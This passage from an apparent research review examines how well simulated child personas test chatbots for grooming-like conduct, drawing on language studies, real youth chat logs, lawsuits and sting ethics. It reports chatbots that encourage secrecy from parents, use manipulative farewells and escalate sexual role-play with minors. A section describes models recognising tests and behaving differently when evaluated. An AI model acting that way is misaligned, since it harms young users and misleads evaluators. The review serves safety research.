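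Bunzeck and Padovani (2026), in *Synthetic Child-Adult Interactions Are Not Developmentally Plausible*, covered older children too. They analysed conversations that GPT-4 had written for children aged 2, 5, 10 and 15, and compared them with recordings of families, classrooms and adults. The vocabulary was a good match, but the structure was not:

- Fragments, meaning utterances without a predicate, made up 31% to 46% of utterances in the recordings but less than 5% in the simulated conversations for ages 5, 10 and 15.
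- Utterances with at least two predicates made up 9% to 27% in the recordings and 51% to 83% in the simulated conversations.
- Neighbouring turns were more alike in meaning in the simulated conversations. Their average similarity ranged from 0.38 to 0.49, compared with 0.22 to 0.30 in the recordings.

These figures cover both the adults' and the children's sides of the conversations. GPT-4 also wrote both sides at once and had to include particular words, whereas a red-teaming persona answers a chatbot turn by turn. Newer models may do better. Still, the findings show that a simulated child can use the right words and yet sound far too orderly.

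This weakens Murali and colleagues' case for their personas. Those personas resembled real children on measures that don't directly count fragments or show how closely one turn follows from another. The match for their oldest persona, aged 15 to 17, is especially doubtful. Liu and Fourtassi stopped at age 5 because CHILDES had too few older children for a robust analysis, and Bunzeck and Padovani had to compare the simulated 15-year-olds with adults.

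Simulated speakers may also be too agreeable. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) reports that models used significantly fewer words of disagreement and negation than people. That study wasn't about children, but the bias would matter for a persona that is supposed to refuse advice or object to an intrusive question. *SAFE-Teen* avoids part of the problem by specifying when its simulated teenager should decline or push back, although the model still generates the wording.

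Children's writing would be a better standard for typed messages than recorded speech. *Can Large Language Models (LLMs) Describe Pictures Like Children?* (2025), for instance, compares models' picture descriptions with texts written by German children. But describing a picture is very different from writing a worried message to a chatbot, so chat personas should be compared with real chat messages.

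With enough real examples, builders could also train a simulator instead of only instructing it. In a pilot study, Bunzeck and Padovani trained a small model on real conversations, and its output came close to the recordings on the study's statistical measures. A similar model of teenagers would need teenagers' messages, and its output would be only as varied as the group that supplied them.

### Young people as judges

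The adults who rated the simulated children in *SAFE-Teen* and KIDBench had no messages from real children to compare them with. In *Detecting AI Impostors* (Schumacher, Rajarajan and colleagues, 2026), middle-school students played a game in which they chatted anonymously with each other and with an equal number of bots, each impersonating one of the students. After each 100-second round, the students voted on who was a bot.

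One part of the bots' software decided whether to reply, another wrote a plain answer, and a third rewrote it in the style of the student's earlier messages. On the second day, students answered questions about their slang and favourite topics, and the researchers used the answers to improve the imitations. Even so, the students' votes correctly identified a bot more often on the second day (86.7%) than on the first (79.3%), though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

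These percentages are less impressive than they look. In the first round, three of the five other players a student could vote for were bots, so a random vote would pick a bot 60% of the time. Each student could also easily recognise the bot impersonating them. The bots ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model well behind the best available in 2026.

The students' explanations are more useful than their scores. One said that nobody had used a bot's usual form of address in about three years. Others noticed that bots kept announcing the hobbies in their profiles, which a real student had no reason to do among friends. Bots' messages averaged 33.66 characters, while students' averaged 8.62. A clinician might find a persona plausible because it mentions its backstory, but another 13-year-old might find that mention strange.

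Young people can be misled by stereotypes too. Some students voted out classmates because their spelling and grammar were correct. If young judges saw only simulated messages, they might favor the personas that make the most mistakes. The judges need to see real messages as well, so that researchers can count how often they reject a real teenager.

Two adult researchers who read the full transcripts without time pressure identified about 92% of the players correctly, so a person does not need to be young to spot a bot. Language models did worse, and their best F1 score in the study was 0.684, barely above the 0.651 for calling every player human. Relying on one model to judge another's imitation of a teenager would therefore be risky.

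### Comparing real and simulated messages

Given the evidence, researchers should compare personas with real young people in a blind test, then check whether the differences affect the chatbot. Murali and colleagues say full validation would need a large collection of conversations between children and AI, which doesn't exist. A smaller study could still answer much of the question.

Researchers would first collect messages from young people who agree to take part and whose parents consent. They could talk to a chatbot about ordinary subjects such as homework, friendships or a bad day, so nobody would have to stage a crisis. Schumacher and colleagues already offer anonymised game transcripts to researchers with ethics approval. These would be a useful start, though students trying to expose a bot don't write as they would when asking for help.

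The simulator would then get the same topics and chatbot as the participants. Both sets of messages should go through the same interface and have names removed in the same way. Otherwise judges or software could learn to recognise the source, as grooming detectors may have done. Young people who are the same age and from the same region as the participants, but don't know them, would read several consecutive messages and decide whether a real person wrote them.

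Suppose the judges correctly reject 70% of the simulated conversations but also reject 40% of the real ones. They accept the other 60% of the real ones, so their average accuracy is 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. With about 400 independent judgments, split equally between simulated and real conversations, the margin of error is roughly five percentage points, so the study would not need to be very large.

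Researchers should also measure the messages themselves, since a persona might fool the judges and still write differently from real teenagers. They can compare message length, sentence fragments, spelling, slang and how closely each message follows the chatbot's last reply. They should compare the spread as well as the average, because a simulator that always writes two sentences could have the same average message length as a group of teenagers whose messages vary widely.

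These comparisons would show whether a persona is accurate, but not whether its inaccuracies change the test result. To test the second question, researchers could rewrite one message in several styles, such as plain English, a real participant's style and the simulator's usual style. The software that Schumacher and colleagues used already separates what a bot says from how it says it. People would have to confirm that every version has the same meaning, including the same hints and information about age. Then the researchers would send each version from an identical new account and have judges grade the replies without seeing the style.

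Suppose researchers test 500 messages, each written in both the simulator's style and a real participant's. The chatbot fails with both versions of 100 messages, with only the simulator's version of 40, and with only the participant's version of 20, so the failure rates are 28% and 24%. Chatbots can respond differently even to identical wording, so some differences between versions are normal, but chance should produce about as many in each direction. A split of 40 to 20 is unlikely to be chance (z = 20 / √60 = 2.58, p ≈ 0.01). The simulator's style would have raised the measured failure rate by about four percentage points.

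A difference of four points would hardly affect a finding that a chatbot often fails, but it could reverse the ranking of two similar products. If the two styles gave nearly equal rates, with a narrow margin of error, testers could ignore slang and spelling for that chatbot and that set of messages. They would still have to check longer conversations, where a small difference in the first reply can change everything the persona writes afterwards.

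## Whether findings about human groomers carry over to chatbots

The children and decoys in grooming research were talking to men, while a simulated-minor persona is talking to a chatbot, even if it writes exactly like a 14-year-old. The table compares these three situations. Its first two columns are based mainly on the chats that Ringenberg and colleagues labelled and on the Australian and Washington cases.

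| | Offender with child | Offender with decoy | Chatbot with persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts | Usually the offender, who may already know the child | The offender, since decoys must not make the first contact | The tester opens the chat, but on some platforms the bot writes first |
| Who escalates | Mostly the offender | The offender, sometimes after a nudge from the decoy | Either side, depending on the bot and the test plan |
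| What each side wants | The offender wants to exploit the child, who may want attention, friendship or to be left alone | The offender wants the same but fears arrest, and the decoy wants evidence | The company wants people to use its product, and the tester wants to find its failures |
| How long it lasts | A median of 16 days in the Australian cases | Often under two days with police, while vigilantes' chats contain far more lines | Up to 20 exchanges with a simulator, or up to about two hours with an adult |
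| How it ends | The child leaves, the offender gives up, or the contact leads to abuse or a police case | The police have enough evidence, or the offender loses interest | The tester stops, the script runs out or a filter cuts in |

Some chatbot conversations also involve a third person, the bot's creator. In *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026) collected the descriptions of 5.76 million Character.AI bots and studied 2,468 closely. Conversations on Character.AI usually begin with a greeting written by the creator, so another user has set the scene before the child or tester types anything. Many of the romantic bots put the user in a weaker position, for example as the character's assistant. The descriptions show what creators wanted, not how the bots behaved, and the platform's users include adults.

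Human offenders have limited time and patience, but a chatbot can continue for as long as the user does, with any number of users at once. Testers can therefore learn almost nothing about chatbots from findings on how long offenders persist.

### Which stages have a counterpart

O'Connell's friendship and relationship stages clearly have counterparts in companion chatbots, because these products are meant to start an acquaintance and keep it going. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) combined interviews with diaries that recorded the chatbots' exact words. Its 16 participants were young adults who were or had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion. The companions raised the emotional intensity, asked users to care for them and repeatedly coaxed users to keep talking. The participants had chosen a romantic chatbot, though, so the study can't show how a chatbot treats a child who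 wants help with homework.

Chatbots can also encourage exclusivity, as human groomers do. *Invisible No More* (McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues, 2026), a report on chatbots and violence against women and girls, describes chatbots that encourage users to withdraw from friends and family. It also cites a Harvard Business School analysis of 1,200 farewells on six companion apps, in which 37% of the chatbots' responses were emotionally manipulative, for instance by making the user feel guilty. One app, designed for well-being, produced no manipulative responses, so a companion chatbot can evidently work without them.

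Chatbots can reach the sexual stage quickly. The Wall Street Journal found a popular bot on Meta's platforms that alluded to casual sex at the start of a conversation. O'Connell's order of stages therefore probably fits chatbots even less well than it fits men.

Risk assessment has no real counterpart in chatbots, because they don't face arrest, but a chatbot's words can still resemble an offender's. In the Journal's tests, Meta AI routinely included secrecy from parents in role-play with users who had said they were underage. The model was presumably continuing a familiar kind of story, but a child who learns from it to keep such things secret may not tell anyone.

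A chatbot can suggest meeting in person, but it can't show up. A bot that described itself as a high-school student proposed meeting a Journal reporter at a real café within six blocks of where he was. The reporter was an adult and told the bot so. A child who believed such a bot might have gone to the café, but no offender would have been waiting there.

Testers who required all six stages of grooming would never conclude that a chatbot had groomed anyone, but if they accepted any single stage, they would count ordinary friendliness as grooming. They can avoid both errors by scoring each kind of conduct separately and checking whether one leads to another.

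### Whether "grooming" is the right word

The argument for applying the word "grooming" to chatbots is that their messages can resemble a human groomer's. MindSite News' *A Pediatrician's Warning* (2026) describes a father who found graphic messages on his daughter's school laptop and thought a paedophile was grooming her. The school principal told him she had been talking to a chatbot. If a parent can't tell the difference from the messages, the child has read much the same things as a groomer's victim. McGlynn and colleagues also point to similarities with grooming, and ParentsTogether Action uses the word for a category of harmful replies.

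The argument against applying findings about groomers to chatbots is that a chatbot may lack a groomer's purpose. A groomer flatters a child as a means to sexual activity, but a chatbot may flatter a child and later write a sexual scene without having used the flattery to lead to it. Character.AI's objection that no second human is involved has some support in law. McGlynn and colleagues find that most child sexual offences in England and Wales can be committed only by a person aged 18 or over, and that the offences they considered require a guilty mind. They propose a new offence of deploying a dangerous chatbot, which would put the blame on the company or person responsible for releasing it.

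Drexel University's *What Happens When a Companion Chatbot Crosses the Line?* uses the term "sexual harassment", which describes unwanted conduct without implying a long-term plan. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, takes a position in between, in which a chatbot can do some of what a groomer does without being one. Its *AI chatbots and companions risks to children and young people* warns that repeated sexualised conversations can weaken a child's sense of what is safe, making it easier for human predators to groom the child.

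Some human intent is involved, because people design chatbots and companies benefit when users grow attached to them. McGlynn and colleagues call the manipulative farewells a design choice. But wanting a child's attention for commercial reasons is different from wanting sexual access to the child. "Grooming-like conduct", followed by a description of what the bot did, is probably the best wording for a test report, because it gives parents the same warning without claiming a motive that nobody has shown.

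### Who introduced each escalation

The rules bar decoys posing as children from starting sexual talk, although Ringenberg and colleagues note that decoys may nudge the offender towards it. With real victims, offenders appeared to do most of the prompting on sexual topics. Chatbot testers have no rule against starting sexual talk and may bring up sex or secrecy to see how the chatbot responds, so their personas can lead the conversation far more than most children would.

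Some children, however, do bring up inappropriate subjects first. In the school chat logs behind *MinorBench*, students tested chatbots' limits with increasingly inappropriate prompts. Kieserman and colleagues read 2,078 Reddit posts, in which some users complained that Character.AI's bots were too sexual and others that they weren't sexual enough. Red-teamers whose persona followed a decoy's rules would never test how a chatbot responds to a teenager who brings up sex first.

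Simulated users can also be too cooperative. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) found that they disclose more than real users and are more easily satisfied, and *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that they are more polite and ask more questions. These findings are about users in general, but a simulated child would probably have the same bias unless its builders told it to resist.

Suppose that testers hold 200 conversations. In 100 of them the persona raises a sexual subject, and the chatbot goes along with it in 30. In the other 100 the persona never raises it, but the chatbot does in 5. The headline failure rate is 35 out of 200, or 17.5%, and the persona started six in seven of the failures. If real children raise the subject in 2% of conversations, the rate in use would be

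0.02 × 30% + 0.98 × 5% = 5.5%,

and the chatbot would have started about nine in ten of the failures. The headline would be three times too high, and it would also suggest the wrong remedy, because the company would work on refusals when it most needed to stop the chatbot from raising the subject.

Ringenberg and colleagues' labelling method could help testers distinguish, in chatbot logs, a bot that introduces a sexual subject from one that responds to a hint. They labelled both sides of the conversation, giving a line "full membership" of a tactic if it was an example of the tactic and "partial membership" if it only led to the tactic or resulted from it. Testers should also record who objected and whether the other side stopped.

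### What real young people's conversations contain

A few researchers have obtained young people's own chats. In *Understanding Generative AI Risks for Youth*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 344 logs from 11 people. They recruited teenagers aged 13 to 17, with their parents' permission, and adults aged 18 to 25. They also studied 30,305 Reddit posts and comments and 153 incident reports.

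Researchers describe two ways that chats between young people and chatbots become intimate. In one, the chatbot turns romantic uninvited, which they say mimics "grooming dynamics". In the other, the young person starts a romantic role-play and the chatbot normalises or escalates it. Some logs also show a chatbot continuing a simulated advance after the young person had refused it or tried to change the subject. This is the closest that chatbot logs come to the pressure some offenders put on reluctant children, which decoy chats rarely contain. Testers' claim that chatbots can do this to young users therefore doesn't depend only on tests with simulated minors.

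The logs can't show how often it happens. Each person contributed 31 logs on average, and one person's chats probably resemble each other. If the correlation between one person's chats were 0.5, the 344 logs would give about as much information as 21 logs from different people. The participants also volunteered, and some may have held back their most embarrassing chats.

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, used 253 Character.AI logs from 11 people aged 13 to 21, some of whom may also have been in the other study. They showed excerpts to eight parents and 13 experts in developmental psychology. Twelve of the 21 adults thought romantic role-play could be acceptable under certain conditions, such as age-appropriate content, while six opposed it for all minors. Many were more worried when the chatbot had led the conversation further than the young person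 intended. Some spoke of grooming, for example when a character encouraged secrecy or was much older than the user.

Parents tended to judge single events, such as one mention of suicide, whereas experts looked for patterns over time. A tester who counts harmful replies is also judging single events. Testers need the experts' approach to find anything resembling grooming. That approach takes longer, since some of the full conversations took up to 40 minutes to read.

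Forum posts add young people's own accounts. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2025) analysed 318 posts on a Character.AI forum by users who said they were 13 to 17. Many had begun by seeking support or creative play, then became strongly attached, and some reported losing sleep or doing worse at school. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) studied 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts relevant to teenagers. Users described comfort and a chance to explore their identity as well as dependence. Knowing the companion was artificial did not prevent guilt, grief or a sense of obligation.

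This last finding suggests that some research on children's attachment to groomers may carry over to chatbots, even though research on offenders' motives doesn't. But posts describe their writers' feelings rather than the bot's messages, and people with little to report seldom post.

Lawsuits provide evidence from much longer periods. Adam Raine, a US teenager, died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In the passages that McGlynn and colleagues reproduce, the chatbot presents itself as the one who truly knew him and discourages him from confiding in his mother. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell, who died by suicide within ten months of starting to use it. Character.AI and its co-defendant, Google, agreed to settle the case in January 2026. DESIblitz's *This AI chatbot perfectly mimicked the predatory behaviour*, which draws on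 a BBC interview, reports that Garcia found thousands of explicit and romantic messages between her son and a chatbot.

These chat records are public because a child died, and the family's lawyers choose which passages to present. They can't show how the same chatbot treats other teenagers, and the messages alone don't establish what caused the death. But they show conduct that developed over months, whereas an hour-long persona test can capture only the beginning of an attachment.

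Much of this evidence comes from Character.AI, which only about 9% of US teenagers use, according to a Pew Research Center study that MindSite News cites. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026) cites a survey in which 59% of respondents said they used ChatGPT. Character.AI has since ended open-ended chat for minors. ChatGPT may not turn romantic as readily as the bots in these logs did.

Real logs can also help check simulated ones. The benchmark in *YouthSafe* (2025) supplements labelled conversations between teenagers and AI systems with synthetic ones. If a safety filter caught harmful replies equally well in both parts, that would be some evidence that the synthetic conversations are a fair substitute, at least for testing filters.

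### Accounts without a history

A persona usually has a new account, without the months of chats that a real teenager's account may contain. This can make a chatbot look worse than it is. The Youth AI Safety Institute received parental alerts only on accounts that had been in use for weeks, and OpenAI's age estimation relies partly on a user's habits. The effect could be large, since Mock and colleagues' teen-aware prompt cut failures by more than two-fifths. A product that infers a user's age from months of activity might give a real teenager some of that benefit, which a new persona would not get.

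A persona's lack of history with a chatbot can also make the chatbot look safer than it is. In the Journal's tests, some bots used biographical details from the test account to steer the conversation towards romance. One participant told Yu and colleagues that they sometimes forgot a character was a chatbot, and had told it about their school and their life. A bot with access to months of such disclosures has more personal details to use than one in its first conversation with a persona. Safeguards may also weaken over time. The developer of Replika, a companion app, says one of its safety methods worked reasonably well in short contexts but, as McGlynn and colleagues note, doesn't claim the same for long ones.

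Testers could measure the effect of account history by using one set of accounts for several weeks of homework and ordinary chat, then sending the same test messages from those accounts and from new ones on the same day. The difference in failure rates would show how much history matters for that product, though a few weeks of homework invented by an adult is a poor imitation of a teenager's year of real use.

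### Models that recognise a test

A chatbot that recognises a test may change its behaviour, much as an offender does when he suspects a decoy. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) assembled 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and had 12 models judge which were which. The models rated a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of the three companies compared did better than its predecessors.

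Two other studies looked for signs of recognition without asking the model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activity of six models differed between test prompts and real ones. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models very rarely mentioned being tested during its tasks. It treats this rate as a lower bound on recognition, since a model may recognise a test without writing that down.

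Li and colleagues did not use child personas, and a model that can identify a test when asked may not do so unprompted or act any differently. Still, child personas could be fairly easy to recognise. One question in *EvalDetectBench* is whether a conversation seems to have arisen naturally, with spontaneous phrasing and an informal tone, but simulated children's language is often too orderly.

If recognition does change a chatbot's behaviour, the measured failure rate is

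(1 − a) × f + a × g,

where a is the share of persona conversations that the chatbot treats as tests, f is its failure rate when it doesn't, and g its failure rate when it does. Suppose that f is 20% and g is 5%. If a is 40%, the test will report a failure rate of 14%. A second chatbot with the same f and g but an a of 80% will appear to fail in only 8% of conversations, though real children would be equally unsafe with both. The error can also go the other way. Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave worse in a test if it detects that nothing real is at stake. With g at 30%, the first chatbot's measured rate would be 24%.

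Testers could use Li and colleagues' public software to measure how recognisable their personas are. They would mix persona conversations with ones donated by real teenagers on similar subjects, and ask the model to tell them apart. Both sets should come from the same chatbot, because the model that wrote the replies accounted for about 11% of the variation in how test-like real conversations seemed. If the model did no better than guessing, recognition probably would not have distorted the result much. If it did better, testers could check whether the chatbot failed less often in the conversations that were easiest to recognise, comparing only conversations about the same subject.

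## The ethics and law of stings, decoy data and child personas

People have long argued about what a decoy may fairly do in a sting, because a man deceived by one may lose his job and his freedom. Nobody goes to prison when a persona deceives a chatbot, but part of that argument still applies to chatbot testers, who also use the chat logs that stings produced.

### The dispute over stings

The main argument for stings is that police can arrest a man before he reaches a child, and no child has to meet him or testify against him. Stings are also cheap. The Appeal's *Fake Victims Lead to Real Arrests in Online Child Sex Stings* cites a 2015 email in which a Washington State Patrol captain put the cost of one operation at $2,500 per arrest. He compared this with other cases, which can take a year or more and hundreds of hours of work per arrest.

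Critics' first objection is that stings can induce crimes. US courts generally call it entrapment when officers induce a crime that the defendant was not already disposed to commit. Under federal standards, task forces are to let the suspect set the tone, pace and subject of the conversation, but some officers seem to do otherwise. According to a court filing described by The Appeal, a Washington detective began a chat in 2022 posing as a 32-year-old woman and claimed to be 12 only after nearly an hour. The man suggested being friends. When he later seemed to back out, the detective sent several more messages, and he eventually went to the meeting, where police arrested him.

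A lieutenant in the same force had told a television station in 2016 that officers don't entice people to do anything they don't already have in mind. "We're just taking advantage of their weakness," he said. Exploiting a weakness may be acceptable in court, but a man can have one without ever having looked for a child. Because critics picked these cases, the cases show that officers sometimes push a suspect, but not how often.

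The second objection concerns the task forces' funding, which US law ties partly to the number of leads they generate and cases they refer for prosecution. A sting may therefore earn as much credit as a much harder case with a real victim. In 2011 the task forces ran 1,354 investigations of adults who arranged to meet minors, and 77% of these were stings. But the task forces mostly investigate abuse images. They carried out more than 137,000 investigations in 2021, whereas US agencies launched fewer than 2,500 stings in the three years to 2020. Stings can't be diverting much of the total effort, though they may well divert effort from protecting children whom adults are trying to meet.

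Nobody has shown that stings prevent abuse. Jean Bruggeman, who heads an anti-trafficking network, told The Appeal that police should record how often a sting arrest uncovers other crimes against children. This would help to show whether the men are dangerous, but it is a flawed measure of prevention, because arresting a man before his first offence would count as a failure. A 2020 Canadian study that The Appeal cites found that stings rarely uncovered real victims, but the US survey of arrests in 2000 and 2001 found that men from stings were as likely to possess abuse images as men who had solicited real children. Researchers would have to compare offences against children in places with and without stings to measure deterrence, which is difficult because many such offences go unreported.

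Vigilantes add further dangers. A 2022 Washington Post investigation, republished in the Anchorage Daily News, counted at least 160 groups active in the US over three years. The groups say they raise awareness, help survivors speak up and deter potential abusers. But one vigilante was shot during a confrontation, another forced a man to jump into a freezing river, and some groups exposed the wrong person. Prosecutors also worry about groups that target only gay men or ensnare people with intellectual disabilities. Another fear is that a man who believes he has talked sexually to a child will go on to approach real children.

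One Indiana group carried out more than 300 stings, which led to nearly 50 arrests. The group livestreams its confrontations, so it publicly accused at least five people for every one police arrested. Some of those not arrested may have been guilty, since some prosecutors refuse vigilantes' cases, but no court tested the accusations against them. The group also earned about $2,000 a month from donations and subscriptions, which gave it a reason to keep finding suspects.

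Software can also act as a decoy. In 2013 the Dutch branch of the children's charity Terre des Hommes used Sweetie, a computer-generated 10-year-old girl controlled by human operators, to identify men who wanted to pay for webcam abuse. It later developed a version that could chat without an operator. Critics objected that talking to an animation may not be a crime where the law requires a real child, and that a private charity was doing police work. Automation also makes inducement worse, because software can send thousands of men a badly designed message that would push a hesitant man to offend.

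### Consent and care in the use of chat logs

The men in the Perverted Justice corpus never agreed to have their chats used in research. Researchers can answer that the logs were already public and that courts had convicted the men. This defence is reasonable, but it gets weaker over time if new software tests still use a man's chats after he has served his sentence.

Removing names from these logs does little to protect the men in them. The originals are on a public website, so anyone who searches for a distinctive line may find the man's name beside it. Researchers can avoid this by describing the messages instead of quoting them, which also keeps offenders' wording from spreading further.

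The ethics of a sting and the reliability of its evidence are connected. Some prosecutors distrust vigilantes because they could alter a chat before handing it over. In one Indiana case, an app deleted the decoy's account before he had copied the first messages, so prosecutors couldn't prove what either side had said at the start. Researchers also need the first messages to determine who began a conversation.

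Using victims' chats raises a harder problem, because the children did nothing wrong and have already lost control over what they wrote. Chiang and Grant worked under a data-sharing agreement with the police force that supplied their 20 transcripts. The agreement required encrypted devices, anonymised transcripts and psychological support for the researchers, and a university ethics committee approved the work. These safeguards protect the victims from exposure, but they don't include asking for the victims' consent.

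There are good reasons not to ask victims for consent to use their chats in research. A request could revive the abuse for someone who has tried to leave it behind, or reveal details to a parent who never knew them. Police may also be unable to find everyone. Four of the 20 victims never gave an age, and one gave two different ages. But a police force can't consent on a victim's behalf in any ordinary sense. It might be fairer for officers to explain research use when a case closes and let victims withdraw their chats, then or as adults. The collection would then be smaller and probably less representative, since the worst cases might be withdrawn first.

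Chiang and Grant also found a good way to limit what they learned about the offender. To check what he had said about himself, they turned his claims into questions and sent them to the police, who marked each claim true, false or unverified, so the researchers didn't need his file.

Protecting annotators can conflict with getting reliable labels. In the study that compared 60 chats with victims and decoys, one person labelled 51 of them alone. A second annotator would have checked that person's judgement, but would also have had to read thousands of lines of abuse. As a compromise, the second person could label a random sample, with breaks and someone to talk to, and read more only if the two often disagree.

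### What changes when the target is a chatbot

The objection to entrapment mostly doesn't apply to testing a chatbot, because entrapment rules protect people from punishment for crimes that the state talked them into, and a chatbot can't be imprisoned. A tester who pushes too hard may produce a misleading failure rate, which is unfair to the company but is mainly a measurement error. The test also doesn't deceive any suspect, unless the persona's account is on a platform where strangers can write to it.

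Testers still deceive the company about who holds the account, and they usually break its terms of service. This is easier to defend when a nonprofit publishes its findings to warn parents than when a company like Meta secretly tests its rivals. In both cases, the false account does the tested company very little harm, and testers have no other way to see what a child's account would receive.

Sexualised text about a fictional minor is a more serious matter. Nobody abuses a child to produce it, but the text may be illegal, and the tester has to store it. Publishing full transcripts lets outsiders check a finding but also circulates the material. Testers can reduce how much they store and circulate by ending the conversation at the first clear breach. If the chatbot has begun a sexual scene with a user who gave an age of 13, continuing for another hour proves little more. If testers want to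 know whether the chatbot would later stop, a few further replies could be enough. For publication, they could describe the sexual passages and show the originals only to vetted reviewers.

An adult tester who plays a suicidal or abused child for hours has to imagine that child's situation and read the replies, which can be distressing whether the replies come from a person or an AI.

### Authorised testing in the UK

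Most persona tests need no special legal protection. Asking a chatbot about calories as an invented 13-year-old, for example, is not a crime. The legal risk arises with sexual material, because a tester may commit an offence by obtaining output that the chatbot should have refused to produce. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes abuse images, noted in *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025) that testers could break the law by inadvertently creating criminal images.

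Since 29 June 2026, sections 111 and 112 of the UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* have allowed ministers to make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to certain listed offences. The defence can cover testing whether a technology may be used to create, or help create, "prohibited material", which means anything to which one of the listed offences can apply. The list includes publishing an obscene article and sending indecent messages over a public network, so it isn't limited to images. The minister Lord Hanson wrote in a letter that the power would also cover testing whether AI gives advice on grooming. In such a test, the tester would usually play an offender rather than a child.

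The Act gives a tester no defence under these sections until ministers make regulations and authorise that tester, and ministers don't appear to have made any regulations as of early December 2026. It is also unclear when a chatbot's written role-play with an invented child would amount to one of the listed offences. A cautious tester might therefore avoid testing the subject on which parents most need information.

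The government plans to control this testing tightly. In *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, the UK's AI Security Institute says it expects ministers to authorise only a small number of organisations, such as AI developers and charities. According to the UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum*, regulations may set conditions, impose fees and make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine. A group of experts will help design the safeguards. Its tasks, according to PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025), include preventing leaks and supporting researchers whom the testing may affect emotionally.

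These controls make sense for images, where a leak would do great harm, but they suit persona tests less well. A small campaign group that spends 50 hours talking to companion bots may not get authorisation or be able to afford the fees, and an authorised developer has little reason to publish its findings. The law also does not require anyone to test. Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing* reports that Rani Govender of the children's charity NSPCC welcomed the plan but said testing should be mandatory.

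### Testers' position in the US

Mithani (2025), in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, reports that no US federal law protects companies or researchers who test whether a model can create child sexual abuse material. Arkansas has an exception for adversarial testing, but a state can't grant immunity from federal law. This leaves engineers at Thorn, a nonprofit that builds child-protection technology, unable to tell which parts of testing are legally risky, so Thorn does less of it than it would like.

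Mithani's article is about images. The federal definition of child pornography covers visual depictions, not a chatbot's text, although obscenity law can still apply to text. A text-only persona test is therefore probably legally safer than one that asks for pictures, but the tester can't be certain in advance.

Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, recommends a narrow safe harbour in federal law. The Justice Department could also announce that it won't prosecute good-faith testing, as it did for computer-security research in 2022, but a later administration could withdraw that promise. Some people fear that offenders would pose as testers, so Pfefferkorn suggests limiting immunity to a company's own employees and contractors. That would exclude most impostors but also every independent tester. Independent testers would need a different rule, perhaps registration with a regulator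 before they start.

This safe harbour would protect testers from prosecution. They might also need the one that Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media requested from senators, which concerns the terms of service that his testers break.

In the meantime, companies rely on industry guidance. The Technology Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026) recommends testing lawful content and behaviour that resembles the illegal kind. This keeps testers within the law but somewhat reduces construct validity, because a chatbot might refuse the substitute yet produce the illegal material, or the reverse. If a test unexpectedly produces illegal material, the company must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such reports, or another relevant authority. The coalition has created a template for telling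 police that the material came from a test, so that they don't look for a suspect or victim who doesn't exist.

The coalition also warns against judging companies by their number of failures, since 500 harmful outputs would be a 50% failure rate in 1,000 attempts but 0.005% in 10 million. This is correct, and a good reason for companies to publish the number of attempts, which they often don't. The guidance is less useful for designing a persona, because the realistic tests it calls for imitate people who misuse a product. It gives no advice on how to imitate a child who simply uses it.

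### Decoy accounts in New Mexico's case against Meta

Decoy evidence helped New Mexico win a case against Meta. The state sued in 2023 after its agents set up accounts posing as children. CBS News reports that the case relied on this investigation, which documented sexual solicitations and Meta's response to them. Three men contacted the accounts and allegedly solicited sex, according to the television station KVIA. Police arrested all three in May 2024, two of them at a motel where they allegedly expected to meet a 12-year-old girl.

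The same accounts served two purposes. They were an ordinary sting against the men, who could raise the usual arguments about inducement. Agents also used them against Meta, to find out what a child's account would encounter, much as a chatbot tester uses a persona. Meta could dispute whether the accounts were typical, but it couldn't claim entrapment.

On 24 March 2026 a jury found Meta liable under New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act. The act prohibits deceptive or unfair business practices, including misleading statements about a product, according to JURIST's *US state court fines Meta for violating New Mexico consumer protection law* (2026). Decoy evidence suits this kind of law because a few documented cases can challenge a company's promise that its product is safe, and no real child has to testify about each one.

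The size of the penalty was another matter. KANW's *Santa Fe jury awards New Mexico $375M in Meta child exploitation case* (2026) reports that jurors applied the maximum of $5,000 to two counts and 37,500 users:

2 × 37,500 × $5,000 = $375 million.

The jury did not explain its figure of 37,500, which equals about a quarter of the state's teenagers. A handful of decoy accounts could not have produced a number that large. The state had sought about $2.1 billion, according to Fox Business' *Meta ordered to pay $375M after jury finds platform enabled child predators*.

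The verdict is weak evidence about whether the decoys were valid. Jurors also heard from a former Meta engineering director and watched a recorded deposition of Mark Zuckerberg, so it is unclear how much the decoys influenced them. The decoy accounts mainly documented what people did on social networks, and a case about a chatbot's own replies might go differently. Meta said it would appeal, and a second phase of the trial was due to start on 4 May.

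### Alternatives to an adult's guess

Testers could still involve young people without putting them in danger, or use records of what young people have already written, but both options have drawbacks.

| Source of evidence | What it can add | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Young people as paid advisers or raters | Whether a persona sounds and behaves like someone their age | Exposure to distressing material, and advisers who may be unlike the children at risk |
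| Donated conversations | Real messages, with the chatbot's real replies | Small, self-selected samples that may reveal other people's secrets |
| Company records opened to auditors | How often each dangerous situation arises | Loss of privacy for children who never agreed to take part |

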